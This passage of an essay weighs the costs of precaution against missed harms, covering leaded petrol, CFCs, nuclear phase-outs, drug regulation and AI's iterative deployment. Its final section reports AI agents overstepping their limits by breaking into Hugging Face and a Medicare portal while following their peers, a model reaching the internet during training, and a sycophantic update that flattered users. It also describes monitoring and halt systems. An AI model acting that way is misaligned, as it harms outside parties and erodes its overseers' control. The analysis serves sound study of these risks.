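| Risk | Existing practices | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
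| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Semafor reported the finding about 18 risks without mentioning the assumption that existing practices would continue, so readers could easily have taken the finding for a prediction of what will happen.

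The survey is good evidence of what these experts believe, including where they expect ordinary measures to fall short, but weaker evidence of how likely the catastrophes are. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group, which is the error Henrion and Fischhoff measured in physics.

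The definition of catastrophe also covers harms of very different sizes. At Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life, a loss of $100 billion equals 400,000 years of life, whereas a million deaths would usually mean tens of millions of years lost. One expert might have had an expensive cyberattack in mind and another a deadly epidemic. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The figures therefore do not show how much the groups disagree.

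The experts also did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same event would cause every catastrophe, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

Researchers will be able to partly check the estimates. Assuming existing practices continue, the experts gave 18 risks a chance of 10% or more and six a chance of 5% or more, so on average at least two of the 24 should cause a catastrophe by late 2030. If none does, that will be evidence against the experts' estimates, but only weak evidence if the risks are closely linked. If governments have introduced strong new measures by then, existing practices will not have continued, and nobody will be able to score the estimates directly.

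The experts could rate only risks that somebody had already listed, because the 24 categories came from an earlier review of 1,725 risks in 74 frameworks. A similar survey of chemists in 1935 would not have mentioned the ozone layer.

### Which effects people can foresee

People can often predict what kind of large-scale effect a technology will have when they understand how it causes the effect and the effect grows with use, as Molina and Rowland did with ozone loss from CFCs. Predicting how large the effect will be and when it will occur is much harder, as the record of technology forecasts that gave dates suggests.

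Effects that depend on how people respond are even harder to foresee. Projections of population and energy use are often wrong by far more than forecasters allow for, even though both have long records. Changes in institutions, habits and political power usually have no such records, so forecasters should probably be even less confident about them. They may be able to offer only a plausible direction and a wide range.

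Nobody has good grounds for predicting the effects of an undiscovered mechanism, as ozone loss was in 1935. The test that Taleb and colleagues propose can still flag a substance that would spread, but it cannot show what harm it would do.

A developer who claims that an effect was unforeseeable should have to explain what was unknown. If people understood the mechanism and were uncertain only about the size or timing, they could have watched for the effect from the start.

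## Which error has cost more

Defenders of precaution cite asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs as harms that governments tolerated for too long, while advocates of open experimentation cite medicines that arrived late and nuclear plants that closed early. Researchers have tried to measure the harm from both kinds of error, but seldom in the same study or by the same method.

### A catalogue of neglected warnings

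The best-known collection of missed harms is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. For each of the 14 hazards in the 2001 volume, the agency looked for the first credible warning and asked whether earlier action could have reduced the damage at a lower cost. It dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. The trade press article *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* (edie) lists some of the consequences, including hundreds of thousands of mesothelioma deaths and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland.

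According to edie, the agency asked its contributors to judge past officials by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight. That was sensible, though the contributors still knew how every case had turned out.

The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. In every case in the 2001 volume, somebody gave a warning and the authorities failed to act on it. The collection therefore can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, or how often a technology does harm that nobody warned about. It is good evidence that governments ignore warnings, which is a different problem from not knowing about a danger.

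Leaded petrol and CFCs illustrate the difference well, because Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors developed both.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Midgley found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. The chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume takes its title from an ancient warning that lead "makes the mind give way".

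In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a plant in New Jersey, and many others fell ill. The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. There the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did. He warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anybody noticed.

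A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good reason for a ban, but cautioned that much wider use might create dangers that such a short study could not detect, and asked for further research. For the next four decades, the lead industry paid for most of that research.

The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. It ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead levels in American children's blood have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, but children who absorbed lead do not recover fully. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million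 points, or about 2.6 each.

Nobody in 1925 could have predicted that figure, but people knew that lead was a poison and that cars would spread it. In the terms used earlier, they faced uncertainty rather than ignorance. A government could have taxed leaded petrol or promoted other additives, such as ethanol. At the very least, it could have paid for independent monitoring, which the committee's caution warranted.

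### Chlorofluorocarbons

For about forty years, people were truly ignorant of the harm CFCs could do. James Lovelock, who had found the gases in the air over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. The European Environment Agency dates the first credible warning to 1974, although it accepts that some may think scientists missed important earlier clues.

Governments did not act together for another 13 years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. They discovered this from measurements taken at their station since the 1950s for other reasons. Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual loss of ozone, but nobody had predicted a seasonal hole over the South Pole. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol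 to cut production, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, which reached developing countries in 2010.

Even in this standard example of ignorance, a rough calculation suggests that manufacturers made most of the pre-treaty gas after the warning. If yearly output grew at a steady rate from 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to 800,000 in 1974, they had made about 6 million tonnes by the warning. Thirteen more years at the 1974 rate would add about 10 million.

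The damage is hard to total, because the extra skin cancers look like any others and some will appear decades from now. Scientists advising the treaty's members said in 2022 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues had earlier simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. People missed the harm from CFCs at first, but late precaution still prevented much greater harm.

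The history of leaded petrol supports acting on credible warnings and not leaving the follow-up research to the seller. Of the two histories, only that of CFCs before 1974 bears on how to treat a technology that nobody has any particular reason to fear.

### Two nuclear shutdowns

The clearest attempts to measure the harm from restricting a technology concern nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. All of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and utilities burned fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose, and people used less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that this increased deaths during very cold weather, and estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident itself.

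The comparison is striking but does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, and a later version of the paper omits it from the abstract. Officials closed the reactors to prevent another accident, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths that further accidents would probably have caused, a number nobody knows. The Japanese government could also have kept the reactors closed and helped poorer households pay for heating, which would have prevented some of the deaths at public expense.

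Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight of its 17 reactors at once and scheduling the rest to close by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They used hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants to train a machine-learning model that predicts each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

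Jarvis and his co-authors found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to Germany of about $12 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution made up over 70% of this cost. An abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. In 2022 a journal published a revised version under the same title, in which they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

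Suppose a major nuclear accident would cost €400 billion. Closing the ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion a year saves money only if they would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 133 years, or about once every 1,300 reactor-years. At €8 billion a year, the accident would have to happen at least once every 500 reactor-years. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

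Jarvis and colleagues report that Germany's coal-fired production stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled. The deaths in their estimate come from coal plants that would have run less if the reactors had stayed open. People in Germany could see the reactors closing, but not that pollution would otherwise have fallen. In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of residents supported the phase-out.

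The same deaths could also count as harm from too little restriction, because German law allowed the coal smoke that caused them. It is correct to blame both the nuclear phase-out, as an excessive restriction, and the weak pollution rules, since changing either policy would have saved lives.

### The 1962 drug law

In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug worked, in addition to proof that it was safe. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over how companies tested drugs and removed the 180-day deadline for the agency's decisions. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the classic estimate of what these changes cost.

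American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model in which the number of new drugs depended on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and how many drugs were already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. In a rough comparison with Britain, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

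The drop in new drugs would do no harm if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand for them four years later. If companies had been selling useless drugs, demand should have fallen as doctors found out, but it hardly changed. He concluded that the law had prevented little waste. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that Peltzman put the yearly benefit at about $100 million, the loss from less innovation and information at $300–400 million, and the loss from weaker competition at about $50 million. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

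Each step is open to dispute. For a dissertation, M. Dale Beckman interviewed executives at eight drug companies and examined industry statistics. Beckman found that between 1963 and 1967 the law had no observable effect on a decline in drug introductions that was already under way. Yearly introductions had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data.

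The test for waste also assumes that doctors learn whether a drug works. Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience without a large controlled experiment and rely heavily on what the manufacturer says. Steady demand might therefore mean either that the drugs worked or that nobody had noticed they didn't. But Peltzman also checked his results against expert evaluations of the drugs and reached the same conclusion.

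Peltzman's article leaves out drug safety, although Congress would probably not have passed the law without the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere. The FDA's Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market under the old law because she thought the tests were inadequate. But about 20,000 Americans had already received it as an experimental drug, and Seidman reports that ten deformed babies were born to women who took it early in pregnancy. Elsewhere, Peltzman tried to compare the harm from an occasional disaster like this with the harm from delaying important medicines. Seidman calls the result highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

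The 1962 law may not have prevented another thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, quotes two drug researchers who claim that thalidomide would have passed the tests required under the law. If so, the law's main safety benefit would have been tighter control of experimental use.

Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines two more recent relaxations of the rules. After a 2017 law made it easier to bring generic drugs to market, more companies entered and prices fell. Mulligan also found that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delay is unusually harmful in an epidemic, so the vaccine result does not show how much harm delay does in an ordinary year.

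### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines in 2021. A court there revoked the permit in 2024.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. Supporters of genetically modified crops often cite such figures as the harm caused by precaution. These estimates depend on when farmers could have started growing the rice, how many families would have eaten it and how much it would have improved their health.

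The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute the starting date, arguing that the rice was late mainly because breeders could not produce a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. If breeding problems caused seven of the ten years of delay, and the loss was spread evenly, regulation and opposition would be responsible for the loss of about 420,000 years of life. The figure would be lower still because vitamin capsules and fortified food would have reached some of the same children. Even the smaller loss would be serious, but hardly anyone has grown the crop, so nobody can establish the loss from its record.

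### Counting false alarms

The German and Japanese reactors could have had accidents, and some of the drugs that the FDA delayed were probably dangerous. The restrictions on them were therefore not false alarms, even if they did more harm than they prevented.

For the 2001 volume of *Late lessons*, the editors looked for false alarms to include and asked industry to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a more thorough search of the literature, which collected 88 alleged false alarms, many of them from a few critics of regulation, including Aaron Wildavsky. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) presents the results in the 2013 volume.

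They accepted a case only if a government had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To decide this, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. They accepted four of the 88 cases. The table shows why they rejected the others.

| Reason for rejection | Example |
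|---|---|
| The risk was real | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Scientists had not settled the question | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only one of several risks | Nuclear power, which also produces waste |
| Removing one risk would have created another | Nitrites, which may lead to cancer but prevent botulism in cured meat |

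About a third of the 88 fell into the first group and another third into the second.

One of the four accepted cases was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some of them died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of danger, but officials rejected this because they feared distribution would take too long.

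The other accepted cases were cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and advice to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Of the four cases, only those involving saccharin and irradiation restricted a product or technology. The swine flu campaign instead exposed millions of people to a new vaccine to protect them.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support their broad conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. They counted how many *alleged* false alarms met their definition, not how many precautionary rules turned out to be unnecessary. The missed harms in their comparison also came from a collection of cases that the agency chose because they were missed harms.

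Their standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If 20 of the 88 cases were restrictions on imaginary risks, but scientists could establish this in only one case in five, the reviewers would accept four, which is the number they found.

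Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers also called risks real without adequate evidence. He wrote that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. By such criteria, a risk that does not exist can count as real. If he is right, the review might have missed some false alarms, but his objection would not show that it did.

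The publisher and the reviewers both favoured precaution. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the same volume, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle to "vested interests" and to scientists who demand too much proof. Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry may have deliberately promoted some alleged false alarms. These views are a reason to read the review with caution, but it at least publishes its definition of a false alarm, whereas many of the critics who supplied the 88 cases never stated theirs. It also shows that a large share of the alarms those critics dismissed had some basis.

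### Why nobody can add up the ledger

The studies measure different things. McFarland and his colleagues counted IQ points, Peltzman counted dollars, and Wesseler and Zilberman counted years of life. An economist could convert all of these into money, but the total would depend heavily on the prices chosen for an IQ point and a year of life.

Lost benefits are also harder to measure than harms. Researchers can examine children who absorbed lead, but to estimate the benefits lost to a restriction, they have to model a world without that restriction, as Peltzman and Jarvis did. A modest change in the model can produce a very different estimate.

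Harms are easier to attribute when they are concentrated. A doctor could link thalidomide to a particular child's injuries, but could not identify a patient who died because a better heart drug arrived five years late. This makes the harms that restriction could have prevented look larger than the harms caused by restriction. Yet many preventable harms are just as diffuse. No one can say which children lost two or three IQ points to leaded petrol. People therefore tend to underestimate all thinly spread effects, including both the benefits lost to restriction and the large-scale effects that precaution is meant to prevent.

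Advocates on each side also choose which cases to record. To compare how often the two errors happen, researchers would need to spend decades following every technology proposed in a given period, including those that governments refused. Peltzman came closest, because he counted all new drugs rather than just the famous ones. But he studied only one industry, and he could only estimate how many drugs never appeared.

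Researchers could learn little about rare disasters even from a complete record. If a type of catastrophe happens on average once in 500 years, a given century has about an 82% chance of having none. In that case, researchers who averaged costs over that century would leave out what might be the largest cost.

The problem is worse for ruin, because nobody survives to record it. Suppose 1,000 worlds adopt a technology with an even chance of destroying them, and another 1,000 adopt one that is safe. About 500 of the first group and all of the second survive. Historians on all of the roughly 1,500 surviving worlds find that no technology has ruined their world. A historian might still argue that she probably lives on one of the safe worlds, since they make up two-thirds of the survivors, but philosophers disagree about whether one can legitimately reason from one's own existence this way. In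 any case, a count of past errors on her world cannot include one that destroyed it, which is the kind that would matter most.

Smaller disasters and near misses are less affected, since people usually survive to record them. The misjudged yield of Castle Bravo and the 13 years between the CFC warning and the treaty are evidence of how people handle dangers they do not fully understand. Investigators can count such episodes and examine how close each came to being worse, if those responsible kept records and share them.

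## What releasing AI systems has taught and missed

Since 2019, AI developers have defended release as a way of learning. They call the practice iterative deployment: releasing successive AI systems to the public so that developers and society learn from use before stronger systems arrive. Most technologies spread without anyone calling the process an experiment, so AI offers an unusual chance to check how well such an experiment works. Trial and error needs errors that are visible, local, reversible and independent of one another, and whose consequences fall on the people who make them. AI releases have met some of these conditions much better than others.

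### From staged release to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue many kinds of English text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company was holding back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic specialists had reacted mostly negatively, and that some suspected OpenAI wanted publicity.

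That May the company adopted a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time, so that people could study each and discuss its effects before the next came out. The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

When OpenAI released the full model, it also published what it had learned from the earlier stages. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. The small increase from the second-largest version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. MIT Technology Review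 reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and its research partnerships worth repeating.

Most of these findings did not come from watching the public. Partners with private access to the models showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and they could have shown this without any release. OpenAI also had no stopping rule. In August it wrote that bad findings might change its plans, but did not say which ones. It also estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably have to be at least 99.9% accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and it released the model anyway, partly to help others work on detection.

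The staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger models.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company gave up this kind of caution. It had expected AI to change suddenly from a toy into something world-changing, in which case developers could learn little from existing systems and could only practise being careful. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

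OpenAI grew more confident in iterative deployment. The first version of its rules for catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023) credited the practice with improving its safety work. In January 2025, its chief executive, Altman, called gradual release "the best way to make an AI system safe". That December, in *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025), he described it as "one of our best decisions ever" and the industry standard.

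Developers have other reasons to release their systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company needed feedback from real use to develop the technology further. Release also brings in revenue, so a developer's belief that release improves safety is weak evidence that it does.

The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves gradually, so the next system will resemble the current one.
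2. Some failures appear only when people use a system for their own purposes.
3. Each release does little enough harm for people to recover and apply the lesson.
4. Developers should therefore release systems step by step and use what they learn to make the next one safer.

The first premise has attracted the most criticism. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that developers who learn this way may fail to anticipate the most dangerous situations, in which something changes abruptly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi calls the company's document strong given its assumptions but disagrees with several of them. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since written that AI is "grown, more than designed" and often surprises its developers.

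Even gradual progress would not be enough if the lessons came too late. Suppose a developer releases a stronger model every six months, and a social effect takes three years to show up in the data. By the time anyone can see the first model's effect, the developer will have released six more models.

OpenAI's leaders have also become more cautious. In November 2026, Altman said it "would be very bad" if the world treated the next four years of AI like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Later that month, he and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

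### Fast lessons and slow ones

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote, which researchers call sycophancy. Users complained at once, and the company started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. The new version had done well on standard tests, and people who tried it in a small comparison had liked it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

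Trial and error worked about as well here as it can, because the public found within days a fault that the laboratory had missed, and the developer could reverse it. But anyone could see this fault in a single conversation. If a model that flattered users more mildly slowly made them more stubborn or lonelier, no user could tell from their own conversations. Relying on the market is also risky, because users in the small comparison preferred the faulty version.

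Effects on employment are much harder to see. Economists at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. ChatGPT had been public for nearly four years by then, and economists still disagreed about whether AI had caused the gap. Interest rates had risen sharply around the time ChatGPT launched, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A study of Danish workers found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in the first two years. Even Altman "thought there would have been more impact" on white-collar and entry-level jobs by now, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

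The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI offered ChatGPT in most countries at once, which left economists no unaffected labour market to use as a comparison. They have to compare jobs more exposed to AI with jobs less exposed to it, and these differ in many other ways. Releasing it region by region would have given them a better comparison.

### Shared errors

Hundreds of millions of people may use the same model, so its errors can be widespread and correlated. Suppose 1,000 clinics each ask a different expert about a drug, and each expert has a 1% chance of being wrong. About ten clinics will get bad advice, and they can find out by asking the others. If all 1,000 ask the same model, and it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of clinics that get bad advice is still ten. But now there is a 99% chance that none do and a 1% chance that they all do, in which case comparing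 answers would not reveal the error.

Shared errors are easier to correct once somebody finds them. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update for everyone. No single company could have done that if thousands of firms had each made their own flattering chatbot.

Using models from several developers helps only if those developers make different mistakes. ITPro reports that "misconfigurations" by one outside testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These competitors were exposed to the same fault because they used the same supplier.

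AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, can also reinforce one another's errors. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the action was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

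### Taking a model back

Whether a developer can reverse a release depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it or switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights (the model's learned parameters), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies, just as manufacturers could not collect the CFCs already in the air. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, for example, so it cannot withdraw that model.

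In the earlier worked example, a full release was better than doing nothing only if the chance of being unable to stop it was below 43%. With published weights, that chance is close to 100%. People can still defend publishing a particular model because researchers can study it and users do not depend on one company. But before publishing, they need good reason to expect benefits, since they cannot count on withdrawing the model if it proves harmful.

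Hosted models can also become hard to withdraw. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been public for only 15 months, with a newer model. So many users objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Nothing prevented OpenAI from switching the model off, but users had become attached to it, an early form of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

OpenAI can now halt further output from its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Halting output prevents new harm but does not repair what a system has already done to other people's computers.

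### Harm before release

Several incidents in 2026 show that outsiders can be exposed to an AI system before its release. The case for iterative deployment assumes that this exposure begins at release.

| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Access by OpenAI's agents to an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | 18 June | Discovered in August; government told on 10 September |
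| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | Tests going back to April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
| Internet access by an OpenAI model in training | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes |

At least three of these began in training or testing. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test that included a research prototype more powerful than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models breached the three organisations during security tests that had been set up wrongly. A policy that controlled only the release of finished models would have taken effect too late to protect the people affected.

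OpenAI designed its own rules mainly around release. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 barred deployment of a model with "High" capability until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks, but required safeguards during development only if a model reached the higher "Critical" level. Altman acknowledged in September 2026 that such frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. ITHome reports that the company now keeps frontier training off the live internet and no longer relies on isolation alone to contain capable models.

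People also found out slowly, and even a good off switch doesn't help an experimenter who doesn't know that an experiment has gone wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. The Australian government learned of the access to its portal 84 days after it happened.

Detection appears to have improved since then. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their closed test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. A replay makes a monitoring system look better than it is, because its designers already know what happened. The September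 incident is stronger evidence because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from detected incidents alone, because that also requires knowing how many were missed.

An episode at OpenAI supports part of the developers' case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had not caught. Tarre writes in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) that the model's persistence had helped it with difficult mathematics but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. Its report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment."

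The episode shows that real use reveals faults that tests miss. But the company learned this from a small group of its own staff, whom it observed and whose access it could cut off. That is much closer to a responsible experiment, by van de Poel's conditions, than to a public launch. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face and the Australian government had not agreed to take part in any trial, so the fifth condition, that those who make an error should bear the harm it causes, was not met either. Altman has defended imposing some harm of this kind, saying that the "world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). In the same interview, he called catastrophic risks unacceptable and predicted that AI would do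 far more good than harm, according to UNIAN's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*.

Much like Thierer, he favours allowing release by default, with an exception for catastrophic risks. He may be right that the total benefits outweigh the harms, but that does not compensate the people who are harmed. The exception also helps only if somebody recognises a catastrophic risk before testing a system, and in July OpenAI did not foresee even a much smaller harm.

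### What a controlled trial found

Researchers can sometimes learn from a randomised trial what they could not learn from a release. One such trial, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, which matters because many people fear that AI could help amateurs make dangerous organisms. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone, and compared how many in each group completed the whole series of tasks.

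The trial found no significant difference between the groups. About 5% of the AI group finished (roughly four people), compared with about 7% of the other group (roughly five). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

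Unlike a public release, the trial had a comparison group and a main measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. But its results are dated, because it used models from mid-2025 and developers had released much stronger ones by the autumn of 2026. No comparable trial of the newer models seems to have appeared. Careful trials thus provide fairly clear evidence about systems that people have stopped using, and the evidence about current systems comes from releases and is muddled. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the same tasks with each major model, since a rising trend would be informative even if each result were out of date.

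AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that falls between a trial and a release. OpenAI replays past conversations through a new model, while protecting users' privacy, to estimate how the model will behave after launch. OpenAI says the method revealed one fault before release and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. The method needs conversations from earlier releases, which is an argument for iterative deployment. But past conversations cannot show what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

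### Effects that tests of one model miss

Other companies build products on top of a model, and some harms arise only from the combination. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way the parts of such a product affect one another.

In one hypothetical case, a firm offers its staff a mental health chatbot, and an employee tells it that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies all this as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. By the end, the firm has a formal report on someone who had a stressful afternoon, even though each part of the system might have passed its own test.

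Testing every combination in advance is impractical. A product with ten parts, with three settings each, can run in 59,049 ways. The companies involved also usually see only the parts they control, so often none of them can trace a fault from beginning to end.

One reply is that somebody can simply test the finished product. Neumann and Singh agree that testing would show what goes wrong, but say it would not show why or who should fix it. Another reply is that developers could publish their models' weights. That would let people examine the model, but not the services around it.

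Engineers often build systems whose parts can interact in too many ways to test, so they test the common combinations and watch for trouble in the rest. This works fairly well for a product that stays the same, but less well for AI agents, which may choose their tools while they run. A failure can then come from a combination that has never existed before.

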